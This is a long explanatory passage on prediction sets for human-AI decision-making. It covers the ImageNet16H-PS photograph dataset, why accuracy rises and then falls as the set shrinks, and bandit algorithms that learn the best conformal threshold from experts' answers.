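These participants never saw a classifier's output. Steyvers and colleagues later used a statistical model to combine the participants' answers with those of five classifiers. They found that people and classifiers tend to fail on different images. The estimated correlation between a person's judgements and a classifier's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. For some photographs, all six people were confident and right while at most one of the five classifiers was right.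 This is encouraging for shortlists, because a person can improve on the classifier's top label only if they can sometimes correctly label images that the classifier gets wrong.

### What phase noise does

Steyvers and colleagues distorted images with phase noise. Any image can be treated as a sum of waves, which are alternating bands of light and dark. Wide bands carry the broad shapes, and narrow bands carry the fine detail. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its bands, and an edge appears where many waves line up. Phase noise shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, so edges break up and objects dissolve into a cloudy texture. Ordinary blur instead weakens the narrow waves and leaves the wide ones in place.

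The noise level ω is the largest possible shift in degrees, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. At ω = 110, each wave shifts by a random angle between −110 and 110 degrees. On average, the correlation between the distorted image and the original is sin(ω)/ω, with ω in radians. The last column below gives the accuracy that Steyvers and colleagues reached by statistically combining one person's predictions with one classifier's, averaged over the five classifiers.

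| Noise level ω | Correlation with the original | Person and classifier combined |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.71 | 93.3% |
| 95 | 0.60 | 90.6% |
| 110 | 0.49 | 85.0% |
| 125 | 0.38 | 74.8% |

### Why the difficulty has to be adjustable

If people are nearly always right without help, no system can make them much more accurate. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) discuss this problem in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, which introduced another image dataset, CIFAR-10H. People make so few mistakes with sharp photographs of distinct objects that it takes very many answers to learn anything from the mistakes. Peterson and colleagues therefore used images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

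People who are nearly always wrong will probably also choose badly from a shortlist, so any gain will come from the classifier alone. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people's accuracy under 65 combinations of distortion type and strength. Under the most severe distortions, people did no better than guessing among the 16 categories. They also agreed much less about which images were hard, which suggests that the images contained little that anyone could recognise.

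Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used only the images with noise level 110, because people only sometimes recognise the objects in them. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez used levels 80, 95 and 110 but left out 125, where people perform poorly.

The noise level also affects the accuracy gap between people and the classifier, so the choice of level can influence the results. Steyvers and colleagues made 320 comparisons across noise levels and classifiers. A person paired with a classifier beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers only within a fairly narrow band, where the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. This test is stricter than the usual definition of complementarity, and it concerns statistical combination instead of shortlists. Still, a good result at level 110 may not hold for tasks in which one side is far better than the other.

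### Answers for every possible shortlist

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez built the ImageNet16H-PS dataset from these images. The classifier is VGG-19, an image-recognition network that Steyvers and colleagues had adapted to the noise with ten further passes of training on distorted images. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez picked 120 photographs at random as the calibration set. On the other 1,080, the classifier's accuracy was 84.8% and people's unaided accuracy was 76.0%.

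The 2,751 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, gave 194,407 answers. Each question showed a photograph with a prediction set, and the 715 questionnaires covered every set that conformal prediction could produce for every photograph. This was practical because the classifier ranks the labels and a conformal set always takes labels from the top of the ranking. Each photograph therefore has only one possible set of each size from 1 to 16, which gives 19,200 combinations for the 1,200 photographs. Empty sets needed no separate questions because the system lets people choose from all 16 labels when a set is empty.

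This design's main advantage is that researchers can evaluate any threshold using real answers. To estimate how accurate people would be at α = 0.1, they compute the threshold and work out which set each photograph would get, perhaps bear and dog for one and only boat for another. They then look up the answers people gave when shown those photographs with those sets, and average the results. They can repeat this for every α and compare the results to find the best one, without a choice model. They can also use the recorded answers to simulate a live run of a method that learns the best α from one answer at a time.

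The dataset has about ten answers per pair, spread across the strict and lenient versions of the system. This is too few to estimate accuracy for a single photograph, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez average over groups of photographs of similar difficulty. The calibration set is also small, with 120 cases. At α = 0.1, coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. However, researchers can draw a new calibration set from the same photographs and still find real answers for the resulting prediction sets. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez did this 50 times.

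Changing the classifier is harder because another one might rank truck second where VGG-19 ranks dog second, and then nobody has answered with the set that contains bear and truck. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez also tested four other classifiers, which were between 69.1% and 83.0% accurate at noise level 110, but had to estimate people's accuracy for these with a choice model. With VGG-19, they could compare the model's estimates with real answers. The estimated and measured accuracies differed but followed the same trend as the threshold changed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) also uses ImageNet16H-PS to compare simulated experts with real ones. This is probably the dataset's most useful role beyond the original experiment, because most work on prediction sets still depends on simulated experts.

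### The alternative of simulating the answers

CIFAR-10H is much larger, but its participants always chose from all ten labels. Peterson and colleagues made it to train classifiers on the full distribution of human answers, not to test shortlists.

| | CIFAR-10H | ImageNet16H | ImageNet16H-PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Labels | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Participants | 2,571 | 145 | 2,751 |
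| Answers | 511,400 | 28,997 | 194,407 |
| Labels offered | All | All | Every possible conformal set |

Each CIFAR-10H image has about 51 answers, so the dataset is a good record of which images people find hard and what they mistake them for. Straitouri and colleagues used it in 2022 because it was among the few public datasets they found with several people's answers for each image. However, they had to simulate the answers people would give with prediction sets, and there was little room for improvement. People were already right 94.7% of the time without help, so a perfect system could add only 5.3 percentage points, compared with 24 at noise level 110 in ImageNet16H-PS.

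Researchers have continued to simulate answers since ImageNet16H-PS appeared. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses CIFAR-10H and the multinomial logit to study how to combine several people's choices. It describes the data as "real expert predictions". The unaided answers did come from real people, Mechanical Turk workers whom the field loosely calls experts, but the answers with prediction sets are simulated.

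### How a stronger classifier would change the sets

VGG-19 dates from the mid-2010s, and newer models are much better with distorted images. In one comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), the best model averaged 82.9% accuracy on a range of distortions, and CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, averaged 70.8%. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six new distortions, again with 16 categories. The distortions had to be new because models trained on web images had already seen plenty of blur and noise. The best models matched or beat the best people.

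LAION-C does not include phase noise, so its scores cannot be applied directly to ImageNet16H. Xu and colleagues also found that people often did better than models when images were heavily blurred. But a current model with the same extra training as VGG-19 would very likely score well above 84.8% on the ImageNet16H photographs.

A better classifier gives true labels higher probabilities, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets smaller. Suppose a classifier's top label is right for 980 of 1,000 photographs. The system offers one label for 900 of them, always correctly, and two labels for the other 100, where the true label is the classifier's top label 80 times and its second label 20 times. People would have to choose correctly more than 80 times in those 100 to beat the classifier, and even perfect choices would add only 20 right answers. VGG-19's top label is wrong for about 152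 photographs in 1,000, so people have far more errors to correct.

More noise would make the stronger classifier fail more often, but people already do poorly at level 125. A stronger classifier might also make mistakes more like people's. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on both images and text made the most consistently human-like errors, although people's errors were still more like each other's than like any model's. Steyvers and colleagues argue that AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, so more human-like errors would leave people with less to contribute.

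### From paid participants to professionals

The people in ImageNet16H-PS saw only the distorted photograph that the classifier saw. A doctor may also know a patient's history or be able to ask another question, and that information could point to a label the AI has removed. A strict system would then block an answer the doctor had good reason to give. The photograph task gives people no such extra information, so it may understate the harm a strict system can do.

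The participants also had little at stake if they made mistakes. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez paid £9 per hour, while Li and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy. People with more at stake might look harder at the photograph or think longer before choosing an answer outside a lenient list, and it is hard to say which version of the system would benefit more. Participants gave about 71 answers each on average, much less experience than a professional would have after months with one system.

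The cases are also unusually tidy. The calibration photographs were drawn at random from the same collection as the test photographs and had the same noise level, so the conditions for the coverage guarantee held by design. Every category was equally common, and the categories were broad enough that annotators had little reason to disagree. In medicine, by contrast, some diseases are rare, doctors may dispute the correct diagnosis, and a new scanner can suddenly change the images. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that they assume a fixed source of cases and error-free labels.

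Some evidence comes from trained professionals. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez cite a 2021 study in which Jain and colleagues tested a Google tool that suggests a set of possible skin conditions. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. This supports giving clinicians a list, but it doesn't show whether forbidding other answers would help them further.

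Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for experiments with specialists such as doctors and warn that these would be expensive. Their own experiment cost £7,150, or about 4 pence per answer.

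## Why accuracy rises and then falls as the set shrinks

In a strict system, the expert can be right only if the prediction set contains the true label. Strict accuracy is therefore the product of two quantities:

P(right) = P(true label in the set) × P(right, given that the true label is in the set)

The expert's overall accuracy is coverage (how often the set contains the right answer) multiplied by the expert's accuracy when the right answer is in the set. Removing labels never raises coverage, but it usually makes the expert more accurate on the cases that are still covered, because there are fewer wrong answers to pick. Shrinking the set raises overall accuracy as long as this gain is proportionally larger than the loss of coverage.

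The second factor can't exceed 1, so strict accuracy can never exceed coverage. If the sets contain the true label in 80% of cases, even a perfect expert will be right only 80% of the time. (An empty set that the system replaces with the full list counts as containing the true label here, since the expert can still choose it.)

In the photograph task, participants can beat the classifier's 84.8% accuracy only if coverage is above 84.8%. At 90% coverage, they must also choose correctly more than 94% of the time when the true label is on the list.

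### An example with ten labels

Suppose a task has ten labels and an expert is right 70% of the time without help. The expert's errors are spread evenly, so the expert picks each of the nine wrong labels 3.3% of the time. The AI offers the k labels it scores highest, with the same k in every case. Under the multinomial logit, if the list includes the true label, the expert picks it with probability 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.033 × (k − 1)).

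| Labels offered | Coverage | Right when the true label is offered | Right over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 95.5% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 96% | 91.3% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Cutting the list from ten labels to five lowers coverage by one point and makes the expert 14 points more accurate when the list contains the true label. Cutting it from two labels to one leaves the expert no way to choose wrongly from the list, but lowers coverage by 12 points. Accuracy is highest with two labels, at 87.8%, compared with 70% for the expert alone and 80% for the AI alone. It would fall by only 0.1 points with three labels, but by 7.8 points with one.

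The best set length depends on the expert. The next table keeps the same coverage and varies how accurate the expert is alone. It also includes two extreme simulated decision-makers from *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), a paper on tasks where many labels are rare. One picks at random from the set, and the other always picks the true label if the set contains it.

| Labels offered | Random pick | 50% expert | 70% expert | 90% expert | Perfect choice |
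|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 82.8% | 87.8% | 90.9% | 92% |
| 3 | 32.0% | 78.5% | 87.7% | 93.7% | 96% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 99% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 100% |

A person who picks at random from the set is much more accurate with smaller sets when the true label is included, but over all cases is most accurate with a single label. So even if people choose better from smaller sets that contain the true label, their accuracy over all cases may not peak at a middle size. Whether it does also depends on how much each removal lowers the chance that the set contains the true label, and on whether the expert can correct the AI often enough to make up for the times they reject its right answer.

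### When expert and AI make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the expert's errors are unrelated to the classifier's. With two labels on the list, the true label is the AI's second choice in 12 of 100 cases. In the calculation, the expert rejects the AI's top label in 95.5% of those cases, as though photographs the AI misclassifies were no harder for people than any others.

Suppose instead that whenever the AI's top label is wrong, the expert would have given the same wrong answer. The expert alone is still right 70% of the time, but all of those right answers fall among the 80 cases in 100 that the AI also gets right. A shortlist can't prevent the shared mistakes, because the AI's top label is on every list. Under the same logit model, accuracy is 80% with one label, 78.8% with two, 77.5% with three, 75.2% with five and 70% with ten. Accuracy no longer peaks at an intermediate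 set size, so the best policy is to let the AI decide, although coverage is exactly the same as before.

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) model this problem mathematically in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*. In their model, the AI and the person each rank all the options with some random error. The AI shows its top k, and the person picks whichever of these they ranked highest. Suppose a photograph shows a bear. The AI ranks the labels cat, bear, dog, and the person ranks them dog, bear, cat. Each would be wrong alone, but if the AI shows its top two, cat and bear, the person picks bear.

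The person can also replace the AI's right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the right label is bear, the AI ranks the labels bear, cat, dog, and the person ranks them dog, cat, bear. Given a list of bear and cat, the person picks cat. Donahue and colleagues prove that every pair of rankings in which the person corrects the AI's mistake has exactly one counterpart in which the person spoils a right answer, so whether the list helps depends on which kind of pair is more common. Their analysis mostly uses the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every two options it puts in the wrong order. If the AI and the person are equally accurate and make independent errors, a list of two is always more accurate than either of them working alone.

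The result reverses when the person treats the AI's ranking as the truth and makes errors around it. The pair is then less accurate than the AI alone for every list shorter than the full one, however accurate the person or the AI is. In simulations with five options where the person's ranking depended less on the AI's, the pair still did better than either alone if the dependence was slight or the list was short. Donahue and colleagues mention two possible causes of dependence: the person and the AI may rely on similar information, or the person may see the AI's ranking before forming a view. Hiding the order of the options would remove only the second cause.

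Research on other tasks gives mixed evidence about how often people and AIs share errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures the overlap as a covariance, which is positive when people and AI fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and language model errors were positively correlated, strongly on forecasting questions from the ForecastBench benchmark and more modestly on a set of social science studies. Prompts meant to make the models err differently turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

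*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found almost no overlap on one dataset, Hidden Agenda, though some of its datasets contained only 5 to 14 cases where the person was right and the AI wrong. The photograph task probably falls in between, because Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's judgements and a classifier's. The ten-label example is therefore probably too optimistic for photographs, but the version with identical errors is far too pessimistic.

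*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* notes in a footnote that there is no reason to expect the pair to beat a good classifier unless the expert knows something about the true label that the classifier's input does not reveal. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are exactly right and the expert's choice adds no information. The expert's accuracy on a photograph is then a weighted average of the probabilities of the labels they might pick, which can't exceed the highest of those probabilities. Real classifiers miss some of what is in a photograph, so people can add information even when they see the same image.

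### Why some cases need longer lists

The same calculation works for a single photograph. Coverage becomes the total probability of the labels in the set, and

P(right on this photograph) = sum, over the labels in the set, of P(label is true) × P(expert picks it from the set if it is true)

The clear, blurred and murky photographs from the explanation of conformal prediction show how much the best set can vary. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are right and the expert, choosing among all four labels, is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong label 10% of the time. The logit model then gives these accuracies:

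| Photograph | Top label | Top two | Top three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 93.0% | 84.9% | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| Blurred | 55.0% | 83.1% | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| Murky | 30.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% | 70.0% |

The best policy is to offer one label for the clear photograph, two for the blurred one and all four for the murky one. The conformal sets at α = 0.2 do this if the system lets the expert choose freely when a set is empty. Average accuracy over the three photographs is then 82.0%, compared with 72.9% if the system always offers two labels. The assumption that the expert is 70% accurate even on the murky photograph makes the system look better than it is.

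On a single case, accuracy can fall and then rise again as the set shrinks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* gives an example with three labels whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert is bad at recognising the most likely label and fairly good at recognising the other two. Accuracy is 44% with all three labels, 34% with the top two and 40% with only the top one. Averaging over many cases can smooth out such dips, but a smooth curve with one peak is common rather than mathematically guaranteed.

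### Searching for the best α

A designer who wants the peak needs to know the second factor for every α under consideration. Straitouri and colleagues estimate it with a choice model, so they can search for the best α before any expert has used the system. The candidates are the m thresholds that a calibration set of m cases allows. The search also needs another batch of cases with known answers, the estimation set, and the expert's confusion matrix from working without the AI. The search has three steps:

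1. For each candidate α, build the prediction set for every case in the estimation set. Score the case 0 if the set omits the true label. Otherwise, score it with the logit model's probability that the expert picks the true label from that set.
2. Average the scores to estimate the expert's accuracy at that α, and subtract a margin of error to get a lower confidence bound.
3. Choose the α with the highest lower bound.

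If both batches contain m cases, the margin is √(ln(m/δ) ÷ 2m), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen α gives an accuracy at most two margins below that of the best α.

This guarantee is loose. With m = 1,200 and δ = 0.1, the values in the main simulations, the margin is 6.3 percentage points, so the chosen α could be up to 12.5 points worse than the best. Because the margin is the same for every candidate, subtracting it doesn't affect the choice, and the search picks the α with the highest estimated accuracy.

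The margin accounts only for random variation in which cases are in the estimation set. If the logit model misrepresents how people choose, adding more cases won't correct the error. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez later found better values of α in the photograph task by using methods that learn from experts' actual answers.

### What the simulations found

Straitouri and colleagues tested the search on artificial tasks with ten labels. They generated 10,000 cases per task, trained a simple classifier, and adjusted the difficulty so that the classifier was right 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They then simulated experts at the same four levels of accuracy. The table gives the experts' accuracy with the system.

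| Expert alone | Classifier 30% | Classifier 50% | Classifier 70% | Classifier 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The largest gains come when the expert and the classifier are about equally accurate. When each is right half the time, the pair reaches 68% accuracy, 18 points more than either alone. There is almost no gain when one is much better than the other. An expert with 30% accuracy adds one point to a classifier with 90% accuracy, and when those accuracies are swapped, the classifier adds no visible gain.

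By contrast, in Donahue and colleagues' model, which has three options and lists of two, a more accurate person could benefit from a moderately weaker AI, but a more accurate AI benefited from a weaker person only if the gap was tiny. This is probably because a fixed list of two always leaves the final choice to the weaker person. When the classifier is much better than the expert, the search by Straitouri and colleagues can shorten most lists to one label, so a weak expert does little harm to accuracy.

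As α increased, accuracy in the simulations rose to a peak and then fell. The α chosen by the search gave nearly the same accuracy as the best one, despite the loose guarantee. More accurate experts did best with a lower α and therefore with larger sets on average, as in the ten-label example. The sizes of their sets also varied more from case to case. The search worked almost as well with little data, with an average gain relative to the expert's unaided accuracy of 47.6% with 160 calibration cases and 48.7% with 1,200.

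Tasks with more labels showed larger gains. When the expert and the classifier were each right half the time, the system raised the expert's accuracy to 68% with 10 labels, 80% with 50 and 83% with 100. But the simulated experts spread their errors almost evenly over the wrong labels, so cutting 100 labels to a short list removed nearly all the wrong answers they might have given. Real people tend to confuse a few similar labels, and a classifier often keeps those same labels on the list.

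The simulated experts were also equally likely to be right on all cases with the same true label, whether or not the classifier got those cases right. The simulations therefore assume much of the independence between expert and classifier errors that makes shortlists work, and real experts with similar accuracy would probably not gain much more than the table shows.

### How real people did with smaller sets

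Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used the answers in ImageNet16H-PS to test interventional monotonicity, their assumption that a smaller set never lowers experts' average accuracy as long as it contains the true label. They divided the photographs into five equal groups by how often people answered correctly, and the participants into a more accurate and a less accurate half. For each group, they compared accuracy across set sizes, counting only sets that contained the true label.

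In the three harder groups, people were more accurate with smaller sets. This was true of all participants together and of each half separately, so the benefit was not confined to people who were bad at the task. In the two easier groups, people were almost always right whatever the size of the set, so smaller sets could help little. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez left out sets with one label because a participant who is offered only the true label is always right. Including these sets would have made the trend look stronger without adding any information about how people choose.

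One weakness of this comparison is that the photographs behind each average can differ. A set of two contains the true label only if the classifier ranks that label first or second, while a set of 16 always contains it. The averages for small sets therefore leave out the photographs that most confused the classifier, and people probably find many of those hard too. Grouping photographs by difficulty reduces this problem but may not remove it. The averages also can't rule out that a smaller set made people less accurate on some photographs, as the attraction effect might. Still, they are much better evidence for this task than experiments with jam.

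Accuracy is measured over all the photographs, including those whose sets omit the true label. At the lowest values of α, every set holds all 16 labels and participants are right 76.0% of the time. As α rises, the sets shrink and accuracy improves up to a point. At very high values of α, most sets are empty, so participants again choose from all 16 labels and accuracy returns towards 76.0%.

This return comes from the rule for empty sets. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez use a version that always keeps the classifier's top label. At its strictest setting, each set has one label, so accuracy equals the classifier's own 84.8%. The two versions behave alike while the sets are large, but shrinking the sets too far leaves the designer relying on people in the version that allows empty sets and on the classifier in the version that keeps the top label.

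## Learning the best set size from experts' answers

The search that Straitouri and colleagues proposed in 2022 assumes that experts choose according to a multinomial logit model, so it may pick a poor α if they don't. The designer could instead try every candidate α on real people and keep the best one, but this takes many answers. With 120 calibration photographs, there are up to 120 candidates. If experts are right about 85% of the time, it takes about 1,200 answers to estimate their accuracy at one α to within two percentage points, and about 147,000 for all 120. In a working system, many of those answers would be real decisions made with badly chosen sets.

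Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez designed a method that needs far fewer answers because it uses each one to draw conclusions about several values of α. Instead of a choice model, it relies on an assumption about what an expert would have answered with a shorter or longer list.

### Thresholds as slot machines

The method treats the choice of α as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces a row of these machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out. A gambler who sticks with the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but testing every machine at length wastes money on the bad ones.

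Here each candidate α is a machine, or "arm", and each case is one play. The payoff is 1 if the expert is right and 0 if not. Regret measures how many right answers the system can expect to lose because it did not use the best α from the start. If A(α) is experts' accuracy at a given α, and α* is the best candidate, then

regret = sum, over the cases so far, of A(α*) − A(the α used for that case)

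For example, if the best α gives 90% accuracy and the system spends 100 cases on one that gives 80%, regret rises by 10.

Successive elimination is a standard way to keep regret low. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes it as trying every option several times, dropping those that are clearly doing badly, and repeating the process with the rest. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives an exact rule for when to drop an option, or arm. After n results for an arm, the margin of error around its average payoff is √(2 ln T ÷ n), where T is the total number of plays planned. The algorithm drops an arm when its upper confidence bound (its average plus the margin) is no higher than another arm's lower confidence bound (that arm's average minus its margin).

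With m arms, the worst-case regret after t plays is at most of the order of √(m t log T). *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives another bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, but its constant can be arbitrarily large when some arms are almost as good as the best, because telling them apart takes many plays.

### A causal model of an expert's answer

Ordinary bandit algorithms learn about one arm per play. To learn about several, the system needs to know something about the answers it did not see. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez use a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify what each quantity depends on. The equation for the expert's answer is

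answer = f(U, V, C)

U stands for the expert's individual characteristics, V for whatever produced the case, including the photograph and its true label, and C for the prediction set. Together, they determine the expert's answer, which looks random only because nobody can observe U and V completely. The value of α affects the answer only by changing C.

The model separates two kinds of question about set size. An interventional question is about how accurate people would be, on average, if the system gave them a particular set. Researchers can answer it by assigning sets at random. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if C had been different but U and V had stayed the same. An example is whether someone who just picked bear from a list of four labels would also have picked it from a list of two. No experiment can answer this directly, because the person has already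 seen the photograph and can't judge it afresh.

Each question has its own monotonicity assumption. Both assumptions concern two prediction sets for the same photograph. Both sets contain the true label, and the larger set contains every label in the smaller one.

- Interventional monotonicity: the probability that experts are right is at least as high with the smaller set as with the larger one.
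- Counterfactual monotonicity: any expert who is right with the larger set would, with U and V unchanged, also have been right with the smaller one.

The counterfactual assumption implies the interventional one, because whatever holds on every occasion also holds on average, but the reverse is not true. Suppose 60 of 100 people would be right when choosing from four labels and 70 would be right when choosing from two, which satisfies interventional monotonicity. All 60 might still be right with two labels, along with ten others. Or ten of the 60 might switch to a wrong answer while 20 others switch to the right one. An experiment would find 60% and 70% in both cases, but only the first satisfies counterfactual monotonicity.

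### What one answer reveals

Suppose a photograph shows a bear but the classifier ranks dog first, bear second, cat third and boat fourth. Four values of α, from lowest to highest, give these nested sets:

- A: dog, bear, cat, boat
- B: dog, bear, cat
- C: dog, bear
- D: dog

The system shows the expert one of these sets. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call the sets it would have shown at other values of α counterfactual prediction sets. Once the system knows the expert's answer and the true label, it can often work out whether the expert would have been right with them:

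| Set shown | Expert's answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Right | ? | right | right | wrong |
| B | Wrong | wrong | wrong | ? | wrong |
| C | Right | ? | ? | right | wrong |
| C | Wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| D | Wrong | ? | ? | ? | wrong |

By counterfactual monotonicity, an expert who picks bear from set B would also have picked it from set C. An expert who picks cat from set B would also have been wrong with set A, because being right with A would have meant being right with B. Set D leaves out bear, so the expert would certainly be wrong with it. This last conclusion needs no assumption about how people choose, but it does depend on strictness, because an expert with a lenient list could still have said bear.

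A very high α can leave the prediction set empty. If the system then lets the expert choose from every label, the expert may see the same list as with a very low α. The learner then has to treat that list as the largest set, not the smallest. A system that always keeps the classifier's top label avoids this problem.

### Counterfactual successive elimination

The main algorithm combines these inferences with successive elimination:

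1. Mark every remaining α as unexplored.
2. For the next case, show the set given by the median of the unexplored values. Record the expert's answer and the true label.
3. Infer the result for as many other unexplored values as possible, and mark them all as explored.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new cases until every remaining α has a result.
5. Drop every α whose upper confidence bound is below another's lower bound, and return to step 1.

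When the sets are nested, testing the median unexplored value of α gives results for at least half of the unexplored values. If the expert is right, the system can infer the results for all the smaller sets by checking which of them contain the true label. If the expert is wrong and the true label was in the set, it can infer the results for all the larger sets. If the true label was not in the set, the expert would also be wrong with all the smaller sets, since they don't contain it either. With 120 candidates, one pass therefore takes at most seven cases, instead of the 120 needed to test each α separately.

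This speeds up learning because, after t cases, each surviving α has roughly t ÷ log m results instead of t ÷ m. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of results, which gives regret of the order of √(t log m log T), compared with √(m t log T) for standard successive elimination. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call this an exponential improvement because log m replaces m. Ignoring constants, the new bound is four to five times lower with 120 candidates and more than ten times lower with 1,200.

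This calculation treats the results recorded for each α as a fair sample, but inferred results can be biased. The system infers results for smaller sets only when the expert is right, and for larger sets only when the expert is wrong. Suppose two candidates remain, and their sets always contain the true label. Experts are right 60% of the time with the larger set and 80% with the smaller. If the system tests the larger set first, the expert is right in 60% of passes, and the system also records a success for the smaller set. In the other 40%, it tests the smaller set on a new photograph, where the expert is right 80% of the time. The smaller set's recorded accuracy is then 92% (60% plus 0.4 × 80%) instead of 80%.

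A learner that simply averages such results will overestimate how well small sets work, and its regret could exceed the bound. It is therefore important to test the theory with people's actual answers.

### Tests on recorded answers

For these tests, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez replayed answers one at a time from ImageNet16H-PS, their dataset of answers for every possible conformal set. They compared six algorithms over 1,080 rounds, the number of photographs outside the calibration set, and repeated the comparison 30 times.

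A method called counterfactual UCB1 had lower regret than counterfactual successive elimination. It draws the same kind of inferences from each answer, but it always uses the α with the highest upper confidence bound next, whereas successive elimination makes a pass through all the candidates. An α can have a high upper bound because experts have done well with it or because it has few results so far, so the method both exploits good values and explores uncertain ones.

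Successive elimination probably struggles in such a short test because its margins of error are too wide. In 1,080 rounds, the standard version could try each of 120 candidates only nine times. With the rule from the bandit survey, the margin would be about 125 percentage points, so the algorithm could not drop any candidate. The counterfactual version would have at least 154 results for each α and a margin of up to 30 points. It might still need a difference of 60 points to drop a candidate, but the classifier's accuracy in this task was less than ten points above that of people working alone. UCB1 can start to favour better values without first ruling out the others, which probably explains its advantage.

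Counterfactual UCB1 also did fairly well when its assumption failed. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this by shuffling participants' answers for some or all of the images. Even when they shuffled the answers for every image, the α the method chose gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best, though a loss of that size would still cancel much of the gain that a shortlist can offer in this task. Shuffling also breaks the assumption haphazardly. A consistent tendency to do worse with shorter lists, which shuffling doesn't reproduce, could mislead the algorithm more.

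The method learns one α for everyone, but more accurate experts tend to do best with larger sets. A designer could learn a separate α for each person if each gave enough answers. Participants in ImageNet16H-PS gave about 71 answers each, enough for about ten passes through 120 candidate values of α, so a personal α would be little better than a guess. Professionals who use one system for months could give far more answers.

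### How well the assumptions hold up

Researchers can test interventional monotonicity by comparing people who saw different sets. The earlier comparison, which grouped photographs by difficulty, supported the assumption. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez later checked a stricter version, which must hold for each true label separately. They sorted the photographs with each true label into four levels of difficulty and split participants into halves by how well they did on that label. People were again more accurate with smaller sets that contained the true label, as long as the task was not too easy. Both checks average over groups of photographs, so the assumption could still fail for some individual photographs.

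Counterfactual monotonicity is harder to judge because no experiment can test it directly. It is plausible in theory, though, because it holds for anyone who ranks the labels in their head, however badly, and picks the highest one on the list. If bear ranks above dog, cat and boat, it still ranks above dog when cat and boat are gone. The ranking can change from one photograph to the next, so the assumption allows people to be inconsistent. It also allows the similarity effect, in which people who lose one option switch mainly to a similar one, which the multinomial logit rules out. In this respect, the learning method assumes less about experts' behaviour than the choice model does.

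The assumption can fail when the list changes how the person ranks the labels. Suppose a photograph shows a distorted bicycle, and the person has to choose between bicycle and chair. They notice thin, straight lines and say chair. If the list had also included car, they might have looked for wheels, found them, and said bicycle. Removing car would then have caused the mistake.

Interventional monotonicity applies regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular, to the true label. The attraction effect breaks this rule, and researchers have looked for it in visual judgements as well as in shopping. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, found it with star-shaped figures but not, overall, with rectangles. They argue that it appears when the extra option is clearly worse than one original option but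 not clearly worse than the other. For labels, this would require a wrong label that is clearly less plausible than the true label but not clearly less plausible than the true label's main rival, and there may be few photographs with such a label.

The rule could also fail because people's attention varies. In an experiment in Dean and Neligh's *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018), people saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They had no time limit, so they could have counted. Adding an action made people more likely to choose one that was already available, and the data "strongly rejected" the rule. In Dean and Neligh's explanation, people look more closely when they stand to gain more from doing so. A new option can make a closer look worthwhile, and people who take one may find that one of the old options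 is best.

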